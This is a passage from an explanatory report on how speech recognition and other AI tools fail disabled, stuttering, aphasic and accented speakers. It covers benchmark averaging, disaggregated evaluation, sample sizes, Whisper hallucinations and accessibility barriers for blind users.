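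The researchers' own counts don't support so strong a claim. Across the four systems, these three features coincide with 36 of the 6,305 errors for African American speakers, or about 0.6%. White speakers also kept "cot" and "caught" apart almost as often as African American speakers did. The vowels may be hard for the systems to recognise, but something else produced nearly all the errors. The researchers also argue from the fact that error rates fell by about half when they scored individual sounds instead of whole words, but this would probably happen with any recogniser, because a wrong word usually contains some of the right sounds.

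### Collecting the missing voices

People with speech disabilities may be the clearest example of speakers missing from training data, because so few recordings of them existed. Dysarthria, or difficulty controlling the muscles used for speech, can follow a stroke or accompany conditions such as Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Between 2008 and 2023, the lowest speech recognition error rates fell by a factor of five for people without dysarthria and by a factor of three for people with it, according to Zheng and colleagues. They attribute the difference partly to a shortage of data. In those years, the largest public English collection of dysarthric speech suitable for training and testing held 22 hours of recordings from 16 people.

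The Speech Accessibility Project, based at the University of Illinois, set out to change this by recording people whose disabilities affect their speech and sharing the recordings with researchers and companies. It then held a competition using about 415 hours of speech from 524 people. No speaker appeared in both the training data and the tests, and the organisers removed test sentences that also appeared in the training data. Twenty-two teams entered. According to the project's announcement, the winners, from Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan, had error rates of about 6% and 8% on the two tests, compared with about 15% and 18% for existing open tools.

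*Fine-tuning Parakeet-TDT for Dysarthric Speech Recognition in the Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Takahashi, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning method, which was fairly ordinary. The team took a general recogniser that was already very accurate and fine-tuned it on the project's recordings. The other leading teams also fine-tuned general models, but they added techniques such as cutting long recordings into shorter ones, so the improvement can't all have come from the new data.

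The scoring was also generous. The organisers prepared two correct transcripts for each recording, one with repetitions and false starts and one without, and counted whichever gave the lower error rate. This sensibly avoids choosing between intended and verbatim transcription, but it means the 8% error rate is not quite comparable with the same figure from another study.

The training data also came mostly from people with Parkinson's disease, who supplied about 73% of the speech. The project made most of the training recordings between April and December 2023, when it was recruiting only people with that condition. The rest of the speech came from people with ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or a stroke. The final test included so few people with the last three conditions that Zheng and colleagues did not analyse their results separately, and the winning 8% is almost no guide to how well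 the system works for them.

More data from one condition did not guarantee the largest gains for it. Averaged over the top five systems, the error rate fell from 17.1% to 10.1% for speakers with Parkinson's and from 16.9% to 7.4% for speakers with ALS. The organisers suggest that the ALS speakers in the test may have varied less from one another. A diagnosis only roughly indicates how someone will sound. Some people with Parkinson's spoke extremely fast, others extremely slowly, and seven of the project's speakers produced very long runs of stuttering.

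All the recordings are of English speakers in the United States, Canada and Puerto Rico. Other languages have smaller and more scattered collections. *CANDOR* (2026), which presents a multilingual collection of dysarthric speech, cites datasets in Slovak, Chinese and Akan (a language of Ghana), as well as a Japanese dataset with a single speaker.

### What newer models can and cannot do

Recent tests suggest that general progress in speech recognition has not made these special collections unnecessary. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) tested 25 recent systems on speech from the Speech Accessibility Project, which by then had recordings of 959 people. They used recordings that clinicians had rated, which left out people who had had a stroke. The best system, Qwen3-ASR, had a WER of 13.4%,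 one percentage point lower than the 14.4% for Whisper large-v3, which was released in 2023.

Fine-tuning helped far more. The team adapted a model called Voxtral-Small to recordings from the project, and its error rate on speakers it had not trained on fell from 13.9% to 6.7%. The error rate of a smaller model from another family fell from 30.2% to 20.4%. Because the training speech changed while the model's design and the task stayed the same, this is good evidence that missing voices had caused many of the errors. It is much weaker evidence about who needs to be on the development team, because the speakers supplied recordings and the gain did not depend on their having a say in what the researchers built.

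Moure and colleagues also tested whether written descriptions of the speakers would help. Many recent models accept written instructions along with audio, so the researchers included the speaker's diagnosis and clinicians' ratings of features such as imprecise consonants or a breathy voice. None of the ten models tested made real use of the information, and several performed worse with it. In a closer check on two models, another person's clinical details worked as well as the speaker's own. The models apparently needed to train on the speech itself, although a speech-language pathologist would find such descriptions useful.

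An average of 13% also covers people with very different experiences. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial services, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The leading services had error rates of about 1% to 2% for mild dysarthria, but every service was above 51% for severe dysarthria with its default settings. GPT-4o sometimes switched to another language when speech was severely impaired. Telling it to transcribe verbatim reduced its error rate from 60.1% to 52.9%, mainly by preventing this. The study had only eight speakers, two with mild dysarthria and four with severe, so the exact figures are uncertain. The steep rise in errors with severity is better supported because Moure and colleagues also found it, particularly for people with cerebral palsy or Down syndrome.

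Adapting a system to one person's speech may help people for whom general training still doesn't work. Moure and colleagues cite a system based on Gemini 2.5 Flash that reached about 5% on the competition's data after receiving a few examples of the same person's speech. But each user has to supply recordings, which can be tiring for someone who finds speaking difficult.

### Changing the settings

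Lea and colleagues at Apple had recordings from 91 people who stutter, far too few to train a recogniser from scratch, so they kept the existing models and adjusted the system around them. They roughly halved the word error rate by changing the decoder, increasing the weight on the language model (λ in the formula above) and the penalty for extra words (c). These settings were sensible to try because 81% of the errors were inserted words.

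They then filtered the finished transcript to delete "oh", which the software often wrote when someone said "um" or "uh", and to remove repeated words when the repetition was unlikely in ordinary text. With both changes, the average error rate fell from 25.4% to 9.9%. The share of participants with an error rate below 10%, which some researchers treat as the point where a voice assistant becomes usable, rose from 49% to 66%.

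These changes have drawbacks. Giving the language model more weight may cause more mistakes on rare words, and the filter could turn "I am so so happy" into "I am so happy". The researchers also scored the output against intended transcripts, so every repetition they deleted counted as an improvement.

The endpoint detector needed an even smaller change. The researchers calculated new thresholds to meet Apple's 3% target for cut-offs among people with mild, moderate or severe stutters, then tested them on other people with moderate or severe stutters.

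| Threshold set for | Commands cut off | Median wait after speech | Wait exceeded 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 seconds | 1.27 seconds |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 seconds | 2.75 seconds |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 seconds | 3.17 seconds |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 seconds | 3.84 seconds |

The detector's training data was the same in every row, and only the threshold changed. A different threshold would have met Apple's 3% target for people who stutter all along, but with a longer wait. Few people would want a three-second delay after every command, so Lea and colleagues suggest letting users choose among a small set of thresholds. That would take little effort, but somebody first has to notice that the standard threshold fails some users. With that threshold, the detector cut off more than half the commands of 7 of the 41 people in the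 test.

One fix would not have been enough for everyone. People with frequent blocks had more of their commands cut off, but blocks had no significant link with word error rate, which rose mainly with repeated words and parts of words. Some people also had trouble before either component was used. Of the 61 survey participants, 25 said wake words such as "Hey Siri" worked for them only sometimes, rarely or never.

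General progress in speech recognition had also helped people who stutter. When the researchers ran the recordings through Apple's archived models, the error rate fell steadily from 29.5% with the autumn 2017 version to 19.9% with the spring 2022 version. The new settings then reduced the error rate by a larger proportion in a single step. However, these results all come from recordings, and the paper does not report a trial in which people who stutter used the adjusted assistant.

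Other products have had similar trouble with pauses. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six services on people with aphasia, a language disorder that makes it hard to produce words and usually results from a stroke or other brain injury. Microsoft Azure's default mode stopped transcribing during their long pauses, so a customer who kept that mode would have lost the rest of the sentence. The researchers had to switch to a continuous mode to test the service properly.

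### Invented sentences in the pauses

A system that keeps transcribing through a pause can also invent text. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, ran 13,140 short clips of people with and without aphasia through Whisper in the spring of 2023. They transcribed each clip twice because hallucinated text tended to change between runs. Whisper hallucinated on 187 clips. One speaker said a few words about bread and peanut butter, and the transcript continued, "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." Another was describing a boy with an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had "killed a number of people". The researchers judged 38% of the hallucinations harmful, for example because they contained violence or made-up facts about someone's health.

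Whisper hallucinated in 1.7% of the clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Silence probably explains part of the difference. On average, 41% of a clip from someone with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the control group, and clips with more silence were more likely to produce hallucinations. When nobody is speaking, the audio contains little information about what to transcribe, so Whisper's output can depend mostly on which words it predicts will come next. Some of the hallucinations, such as "Thank you for watching!", resemble the captions of online videos.

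An experiment by Mei and colleagues supports this explanation. They transcribed their original recordings in October 2023 and confirmed 56 hallucinations, 53 of them in transcripts of people with aphasia. They then edited some of the clips, for example by adding a few seconds of silence. The edited clips produced 85 hallucinations for people with aphasia and 65 for the control group. Transcripts of fluent speakers also seem to contain invented sentences when there is enough silence around the words.

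This makes exclusion only part of the explanation. Koenecke and colleagues urge OpenAI to involve people with aphasia in designing Whisper, and doing so would have exposed the problem sooner and shown whom it hurts most. But at a rate of 1.2%, a careful check of a few hundred clips from fluent speakers would probably have found several hallucinations too. The software's design clearly matters as well, since five competing companies' services produced no comparable hallucinations on the 187 clips. That comparison favors the competitors, however, because the researchers had chosen those clips for Whisper's failures.

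Engineers have since reduced the problem. When the researchers retested the 187 clips in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it hallucinated on only 12. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), which describes a model for verbatim transcription, reports no harmful hallucinations on the same aphasia recordings, although the model got stuck repeating itself on 10 of them. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that Whisper large-v3 still produced text for 87% of recordings that contained no speech. Adjusting the model's internal activity as it processed the sound cut this to 27% but slightly reduced its accuracy on real speech.

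Older versions of a model can stay in use long after a fix exists, and their output can remain in use even longer. As *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out, developers have trained other recognisers, including Distil-Whisper, on transcripts that Whisper produced, so its faults can appear in products that don't carry its name.

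## How benchmarks and averages hide the people a system fails

When developers decide whether a new speech recogniser is better than the old one, they usually compare the two models' average word error rates on a benchmark. An average can improve while the system gets worse for some of the people in it. If the speakers fall into k groups, the overall error rate is a weighted sum of the groups' rates:

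WER = w₁ × WER₁ + w₂ × WER₂ + … + wₖ × WERₖ

Each weight w is a group's share of the benchmark, and the weights add up to 1. In this invented example, one group makes up 95% of the speakers and the other 5%.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 35% | 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 35 = 6.5% |
| New model | 4% | 45% | 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 45 = 6.05% |

The new model scores better, although it makes nearly one error for every two words spoken by people in the smaller group. With these weights, a one-point gain for the larger group outweighs any loss of less than 19 points for the smaller one (0.95 / 0.05 = 19). For a group that makes up 1% of speakers, such as people who stutter, the threshold is 99 points.

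Something similar has happened with real models. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech recognisers on Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. The overall error rate fell from 12.6% with Whisper medium to 11.0% with the larger and newer Whisper large-v3, but for speakers with Indian accents it rose from 13.2% to 19.0%. These speakers supplied only about 3% of the recordings, so the increase added less than 0.2 percentage points to the average. About half of large-v3's errors on their speech were inserted words, many of them produced when the model got stuck repeating a phrase such as "the 1st day of".

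One benchmark can also give a misleading picture of a group. For *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) recorded role-played customer service calls in 14 accents. On these calls, large-v3's error rate for Indian speakers was 11.9%, better than its 15.0% average for all accents. The older large-v2 had an error rate of 33.0% for Indian speakers.

### How a leaderboard sets the weights

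Many developers compare their models on the Open ASR Leaderboard, hosted by the AI company Hugging Face. It ranks models by their average word error rate (WER) across several datasets (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, *Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2025). Each dataset counts equally, whatever its size, so that no single one dominates (*RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, 2026).

This is sensible, but it means that whoever picks the datasets also decides how much each kind of speech counts. The main English ranking uses eight datasets. Two of them contain audiobooks from a collection called LibriSpeech, which make up about 6% of the hours but a quarter of the score. CORAAL, a collection of interviews with African American speakers, has 159 hours of speech but counts only in a separate ranking for long recordings.

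The main ranking does include speakers with other accents. One dataset consists of meetings among mostly non-native speakers, and two others contain business calls and meetings with varied accents. But the leaderboard gives only one figure for each dataset, which again combines results for speakers a model transcribes well with results for speakers it transcribes poorly.

In March 2026 the top ten models had average error rates between 5.42% and 6.05%. If a group counted for 5% of the average, the tenth-place model could reach first by cutting its error rate for that group by about 13 percentage points. Competition could therefore encourage developers to help small groups that their models serve badly, but only if those groups are in the benchmark.

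### Are accent gaps closing?

The choice of benchmark would matter less if newer models were closing these gaps anyway. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether they were, using 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 by eight organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba. They used eight datasets of accented English from four collections that none of the developers had used for testing. In each dataset, they measured the gap between the accent with the highest average error rate and a standard accent, either Mainstream US English or Standard Southern British English, by subtracting the standard accent's error rate from the higher one.

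The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between Irish and southern English speakers, to 26 points, between Vietnamese and American speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. It narrowed significantly over time in only two datasets. In one of these, even the system that did best with Vietnamese accents had a gap of 10 points. In the other, which covers Britain and Ireland, the gap widened back to its average with the latest releases.

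Metzger and colleagues also found that when a later system did worse than an earlier one, the error rate rose more, on average, for speakers with minority accents. In L2-Arctic, the dataset where Vietnamese speakers fared worst on scripted sentences, the average increase was 11.4 points for them and 3.9 for Americans. The average increase was larger for the minority accent in all eight datasets, and the difference was significant in six.

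The largest setback came with MMS, which Meta released in 2023. On one set of short sentences, its error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher than that of the preceding system, Whisper large-v2. When a Korean speaker in another dataset read "Please call Stella. Ask her", MMS transcribed this as "please costella escr".

### Benchmarks as language policy

Metzger and colleagues trace the problem to the benchmarks that developers choose. The developers' ten technical reports describe 61 evaluations, but only 12 used a dataset meant to cover different accents, and four reports included no such evaluations. The count of 12 is slightly low because it leaves out OpenAI's test of Whisper on CORAAL. All ten reports included tests of mainstream US English, often in several settings, such as audiobooks and phone calls.

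The researchers call this pattern a de facto language policy. Developers who keep choosing the same benchmarks act as if American English matters most, although nobody has ruled that it does. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) extends the argument to training data and the assumptions about language built into models. It notes that English counts as well resourced even though Jamaican Patwa and Caribbean Creoles remain underrepresented.

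The argument also explains how a choice of benchmark could cause harm when a team adds languages or tasks to a model. The team will run the standard benchmarks to check that English has not become much worse. It will notice a drop in performance on standard accents but can easily miss one on other accents.

MMS fits this explanation, because Meta built it to cover more than 1,000 languages and used no accent benchmark. But covering so many languages may also have made it less accurate. Srivastav and colleagues found that two NVIDIA models became less accurate in English when the company extended them to 25 languages. A better test of the explanation would compare similar models whose developers checked accents with ones whose developers didn't. Whisper's developers used more accent benchmarks than any other team in the audit, but its large-v3 model still did badly with Indian accents on Common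 Voice.

Treating the 16 systems as a sequence also has problems. They come from different teams with different aims, and MMS was not a replacement for Whisper, so someone with a Nkore accent who used Whisper in 2022 could have kept using it. Metzger and colleagues reply that they want to describe the field as a whole, and the comparison is reasonable for that purpose. It is less informative about the best system available to a particular speaker in a given year.

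The gap may have narrowed more than the headline result suggests. With only 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap must be at least about 0.5 in magnitude to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate narrowing. Setbacks measured in percentage points also tend to be larger for groups whose error rates are already high. In the dataset of unscripted L2-Arctic speech, the American comparison is a single recording of one of the researchers, which is far too little to represent an accent.

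Many of the speakers had learned English as a second language. They may hesitate or mispronounce words, and people can also find them harder to understand, so part of the gap might remain whichever benchmarks developers used. Beck and colleagues recruited people native to each region, including Scotland and Wales, which helps address this problem. This table shows the error rates for some of the accents, both averaged over 12 open models and for the most accurate model tested.

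| Accent | Average of 12 models | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Australian | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| General American | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| African American Vernacular | 10.1% | 7.2% |
| British | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| Welsh | 12.1% | 9.5% |
| Indian | 13.9% | 10.3% |
| Scottish | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Singaporean | 14.8% | 10.9% |

Scottish speakers fared about as badly as Indian and Singaporean speakers, so learning English later in life cannot be the whole explanation. The best model made fewer errors than average with every accent in the table, but still made more than twice as many with Scottish speakers as with General American speakers.

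Other results from 2026 are mixed. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found that two recent models, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni, transcribed all the accents in its test about equally well, with error rates between 5.8% and 9.1%. But the voices were synthetic and may have been clearer or less varied than those of real speakers. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) also used synthetic voices, but found that OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 correctly answered 93.8% of comprehension questions spoken in a General American voice and 88.1% of those spoken in a Mandarin-accented one.

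Quiet recordings can also hide a gap. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) reports an experiment that paired speech with still pictures of faces. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average word error rate of 9.8% for Indian accents and 8.2% for American ones. With other people talking in the background, the rates rose to 38.0% and 24.1%. Newer models have probably narrowed some accent gaps, particularly in good conditions, but have not removed them.

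### Reporting results by group

The obvious remedy is to report a separate score for each group. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) call this disaggregated evaluation in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*. They compare it with clinical trials in the United States, for which the Food and Drug Administration requires separate results by race, gender and age. The 2020 study of racial disparities in speech recognition was a disaggregated evaluation.

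*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that classified people's gender from photographs. All three had a higher error rate for darker-skinned women than for women overall or darker-skinned people overall. Reporting results only by gender or only by skin tone would have understated how often the programs misclassified darker-skinned women.

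Existing benchmarks included too few darker-skinned women for the study. These women appeared in 7.4% of the images in one dataset and 4.4% in another. On the second, a program that misclassified all of them could still have scored 95.6% overall accuracy. Buolamwini and Gebru instead collected official photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, so that their dataset was roughly balanced by gender and skin tone.

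*Gender Shades* showed a disparity more clearly than it explained it. Barocas and colleagues note that lighting and pose were fairly constant in the portraits, but that the study did not account for age, hairstyle or glasses. The study still had practical effects. Follow-up work found that the companies had addressed the disparities. One later announced that it would stop developing face-based AI, and another that it would not sell face recognition to US police departments. Measuring and publishing these failures seems to have prompted improvements without the affected people first joining the companies' development teams.

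### Which groups, and which score?

Developers who decide on their own which groups to test are likely to use whatever categories their data already contains. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dataset with an "Asian" dialect category that combines speakers from South and East Asia. A good score for this category might be weak evidence of how well the system works for speakers from either region.

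Herron and colleagues recommend asking sociologists and phoneticians which groups to record. People in those groups may know of divisions that neither kind of expert would think of. In the Apple recordings, for example, blocks and repeated words caused different faults, and a single figure for "people who stutter" would hide that difference. Someone who stutters could have suggested measuring the two separately before the test began.

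Barocas and colleagues also distinguish social categories, such as race, from observable properties, such as skin tone. Social categories matter because people face discrimination based on them. The software may respond more directly to observable properties, but a finding about skin tone does not automatically apply to race.

Once the groups are defined, developers must choose how to compare them. One option is the worst-group score, the highest error rate in any group. In the invented example it rises from 35% to 45%, so the new model no longer looks better. Another option is the gap between the best and worst groups, in percentage points or as a ratio. These measures can give conflicting results, as they did for three of the models that Ginjala and colleagues tested on speech from Fair-Speech, a dataset of commands to voice assistants.

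| Model | White speakers | Black speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.0 |

Qwen3-ASR has the highest ratio of the three, yet it is the most accurate for Black speakers. Most Black speakers would presumably prefer it to Whisper, even though it gives white speakers a larger relative advantage. A developer who minimised only the ratio would choose Whisper and could even prefer Wav2Vec2 to Qwen3-ASR. Ginjala and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting each group's error rate along with the ratio.

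None of these scores reflects which words a system gets wrong. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested voice assistants for banking with British accents. One system turned "How much have I spent at Tesco last year?" into "Hi Monte Santesco last year", which lost the shop's name and made the request impossible to fulfil. Another had a word error rate of 49.8% in noisy conditions but still got 67% of results exactly right, because most of its errors were filler words. For voice banking, developers would learn more by comparing how often each group's requests succeed.

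### Intersections and misleading comparisons

A difference between two groups' scores may have nothing to do with the trait that distinguishes the groups. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that two models with error rates of about 2% to 3% on LibriSpeech reached about 38% on recordings of Nepali speakers. That is a serious failure, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of accent, because the two sets of recordings also differ in speakers, equipment and text.

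The same problem can arise within a dataset. Fair-Speech has 593 speakers, and recognisers appear to do far worse with the men than with the women. But the men are much more likely to be Black. When Herron and colleagues compared groups that differed only in gender, men no longer had a consistent disadvantage. In the equivalent comparison for race, Black speakers still had higher error rates than average on all three models tested.

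When speakers were compared by first language, those who had learned English later often seemed easier to recognise than native speakers. Separating the native speakers by ethnicity largely explained this, since Black native speakers had the higher error rates. A company that looked only at first language might have concluded that its software was especially good for non-native speakers.

These comparisons soon leave too few people in each group. Fair-Speech sorts its speakers into seven ethnic groups, two genders, four age bands and three levels of socioeconomic status, which makes 168 combinations with an average of 3.5 speakers each. Whisper's error rate was highest for a small subset of Native Hawaiian speakers, although it was much lower for Native Hawaiians as a whole than for Black speakers. The subset's high error rate could reflect a real problem or just a few unusual voices.

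*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) proposes using regression to estimate how well a model performs for small groups defined by a combination of traits. The regression uses data from larger, related groups as well as from the few people in each small group. However, relying on other groups' data may hide a problem unique to one small group.

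### How many speakers a test needs

Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of speakers required in each group:

n ≈ 2 (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap the test should be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of individual speakers' error rates, which measures how much people within a group differ. The value of z₁ depends on the significance level, and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. The value of z₂ depends on the test's power, which is the chance of detecting the gap if it exists, and is 0.84 for 80% power.

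Suppose the gap is 5 points and the standard deviation is 15 points, which Herron and colleagues consider a reasonable estimate. Then

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 5² ≈ 141 speakers per group.

Detecting a 10-point gap would require only about 35 people, compared with 141 for a 5-point gap, because halving the gap quadruples the number of people needed. Recording more sentences from each person helps only up to a point, because the differences between people remain. A company would need to test about 14,000 randomly chosen people to find 141 who stutter, so it would have to recruit them deliberately.

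Most accent tests are much smaller than this. Beck and colleagues had 10 to 16 speakers per accent. With 10 speakers per group and the same standard deviation, a test could reliably detect only gaps of about 19 points or more, and the average gap between Scottish and General American speakers was 7. Their results are probably more precise than that, because each person supplied up to an hour of speech, which makes individual error rates steadier. If the standard deviation were 5 points, 10 speakers per group could reliably reveal a gap of about 6. The agreement among 12 models adds only limited reassurance, since they all transcribed the same people.

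Small groups also affect Metzger and colleagues' choice of the worst accent. One of their collections has 102 second-language speakers from 21 language backgrounds, about five per background. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the worst of 21 such groups would on average appear about 13 points worse than the typical group even if all the accents were equally easy to recognise. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole 26-point gap for Vietnamese speakers in that collection, but it may well have inflated it.

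Researchers should also calculate each speaker's error rate before averaging, as Herron and colleagues advise. Otherwise someone who talks for an hour counts far more than someone who manages a few sentences, which could particularly disadvantage people who find speaking tiring. For the same reason, confidence intervals should reflect the number of speakers rather than recordings. Ginjala and colleagues report intervals for each group, but if they treated every recording as independent, those intervals are too narrow.

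Herron and colleagues also make a riskier suggestion. They remove speakers with extremely high error rates, on the grounds that such results probably reflect something peculiar to the individual. This makes the estimate for a group more stable, but it could exclude the people the system fails most. A person with an unrecorded speech disability, for example, might look like an outlier in a study of accents. It would be safer to calculate the results with and without these speakers and then listen to their recordings.

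### The cost of collecting group data

To report results by group, researchers need to know who belongs to each one, and that information can be harmful. Barocas and colleagues warn that some people may not want an evaluation to take place, whatever its benefits, and ask who should decide. Researchers can guess people's race or gender from their faces instead of asking, but the guesses may be wrong, and people may object to having labels imposed on them.

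Asking people directly is usually better, though each additional answer makes a person easier to identify. In a dataset of a few hundred people, ethnicity, age, gender and income together may be enough to identify someone, and the dataset also includes a recording of their voice. Someone who hides a stutter at work has good reason not to want it recorded. If the people with the most to lose decline to take part, the evaluation will leave them out too.

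The law can also restrict this work. Some countries forbid the analysis of ethnic minorities, according to Herron and colleagues, who cite a French data law from 1978. In the United States, an Illinois law on biometric information has led to many lawsuits over how companies collect and use residents' data. Using public photographs, as *Gender Shades* did, is quicker than recruiting people, but a licence from the photographer does not mean the person in the picture has agreed to its use.

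Measuring features of speech can reduce the need for personal labels. Herron and colleagues suggest measuring speaking rate and how often someone uses features of a dialect, and they mention methods that automatically look for poorly served speakers. For voice assistants, developers could group commands by their longest pause. This would show whether an end-of-speech detector often interrupts people who pause for more than a second, without requiring anyone to disclose a stutter. Developers would still have to ask those people why they paused and how much the interruptions mattered to them.

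## Accessibility barriers and errors that users cannot check

Even separate error rates for each group don't capture two problems that disabled people can have with AI. They may be unable to operate a product, so its accuracy makes no difference to them. Or they may operate it easily but be unable to tell when its output is wrong.

One blind or low-vision job applicant faced both an inaccessible test and AI output they couldn't check. The test included questions about images they couldn't see, so they asked ChatGPT to describe the images, but its descriptions kept changing. They thought this might be why they didn't get the job. Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026) report this case in *The AI Quagmire*, from a large survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, a US non-profit.

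### Using software without seeing it

Many blind people use computers and phones with a screen reader, which turns the contents of the screen into speech or braille. It works mainly from the code behind the page, which gives each item's name and type, such as heading, link or button. The user moves through these items with a keyboard or touchscreen gestures, and can jump from one heading to the next. This doesn't work properly when the code lacks names or types. For example, if a button shows only a picture of a paper plane and the developer hasn't added a written label such as "Send", the user may hear only "button".

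Chatbots are harder to make accessible than ordinary web pages because new text keeps appearing. A screen reader may not announce a new reply unless the developer has marked that part of the page as a "live region". *Touching or Chatting* (2026), a study of how blind people learn about charts, describes a chat page that the researchers tested and revised with a blind co-author. The page announces "AI is thinking" and reads out each reply. Every message is also a heading, so the user can jump between messages, and a hidden label before each one identifies the speaker. These features are not technically difficult to add, but developers have to know that they are needed.

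Some people need more than a chat window that works with a screen reader. Five blind and low-vision students helped design an AI assistant for a programming course (Georgia Tech, 2026). They wanted it to guide them around the interface without visual cues and tell them where the problems in their code were.

AI tools that describe photographs pose a different problem, because the user has to aim a camera at something they can't see. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), 9 of the 12 blind and low-vision participants found framing a picture difficult. "I don't know how far away from the object to hold the phone," one said. Some apps help with sound. One participant used a document scanner with a tone that became louder and steadier as the aim improved, and another waited for the app Seeing AI to announce that a face was in the centre. A sighted tester might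 not notice that an app lacked such guidance, because they could look at the screen.

*Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), a second report on the American Foundation for the Blind survey, found that the most common suggestions for image description tools were for better accessibility, including a good non-visual way to take pictures. One totally blind person, whose app kept reporting that there wasn't enough light, wanted it to turn on the phone's flashlight automatically.

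### Learning to use AI and applying for jobs

The survey ran from July to October 2025 and covered 1,070 AI users with disabilities or health conditions and 665 without. Most had no trouble learning to use AI, and 92% had learned at least partly by trying it out. But 10% of the disabled participants had faced an accessibility barrier while learning, compared with 4% of the others. Common barriers were inaccessible videos, material that was hard to understand and training that required a mouse. One participant described a school training session that took place entirely on a screen at the front of the room, and said they could not see the screen.

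The true figure may be higher, because the survey included only people who used AI at least occasionally. This excluded anyone who had given up because they could not operate the software. The participants were also unusually well educated, with about 72% holding at least a bachelor's degree, and may have been better than most people at working around barriers.

In the two years before the survey, 197 participants had taken an automated test or interview for a job. Of the disabled test-takers, 21 (15.4%) had problems with it other than time limits or changes to their computers, compared with 3 (4.9%) of the non-disabled ones. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain part of the difference, and some of the tests did not involve AI.

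The participants' accounts show more clearly what went wrong. One blind or low-vision person took an English test that warned sternly against having other applications open. They closed their screen reader and hired a friend to click the buttons. A physically disabled applicant had to submit a video showing a 270-degree view of their face, although they could not hold their phone or turn their head to the right. The warning about other applications was presumably meant to prevent cheating, and its designers may not have realised that some applicants need another application to read the screen. Even if AI then scored everyone's answers fairly, the test would still put these applicants at a disadvantage. (AI job interviews have also drawn legal complaints.)

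Self-driving cars can have the same kind of problem. Of the 35 blind and low-vision participants who had ridden in one, 49% said the experience was fully accessible, compared with 75% of sighted riders. One blind or low-vision rider explained that the app used a map pin to set the destination. If they couldn't place the pin, the car might drop them off in the wrong place, even if it drove well.

### Chatbots and the websites that AI writes

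The usual standard for digital accessibility is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a detailed set of requirements for web pages. Companies can publish a report on how well a product meets them. *A Protocol for Evaluating the Accessibility of AI-Generated Educational Materials* (2026) found such reports for the web version of Google's Gemini and for an iPhone app for business users of Anthropic's Claude, but none for ChatGPT. None of the three companies claimed that the documents or images its assistant produces would meet the guidelines. A product without a report may still be accessible, but disabled customers have to try it to find out.

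Automated checkers can also test an interface, but their results may conflict. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a research review, includes a comparison of early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Bard passed one checker, but another found 26 issues in the code that describes its page to screen readers. ChatGPT failed the first checker, but the second found no such issues.

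The evidence is better for websites that AI builds for other people. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 90 websites from plain-language descriptions. They used three agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, with four recent models. The websites were course catalogues, meal planners and travel journals with charts. In the descriptions, the researchers listed the features they wanted and left accessibility to the agents.

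The agents scored perfectly on functional tests for 80 of the 90 websites, but all 90 had accessibility faults. On average, automated checkers found faults in 80 elements per website, such as buttons or pieces of text. Every website had text with too little contrast against its background, and 58 had elements without a proper name or role for a screen reader. The agents mentioned accessibility in 39 of the 81 runs with readable reasoning. Nearly half of their actions came in the final phase, when they checked their work. But they never ran a check specifically for accessibility, so they were in effect testing the websites for a default user who can see the screen and use a mouse.

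*From Code to Compliance* (2025) had already described a web page written by ChatGPT that also had poor contrast and did not work fully with a keyboard.

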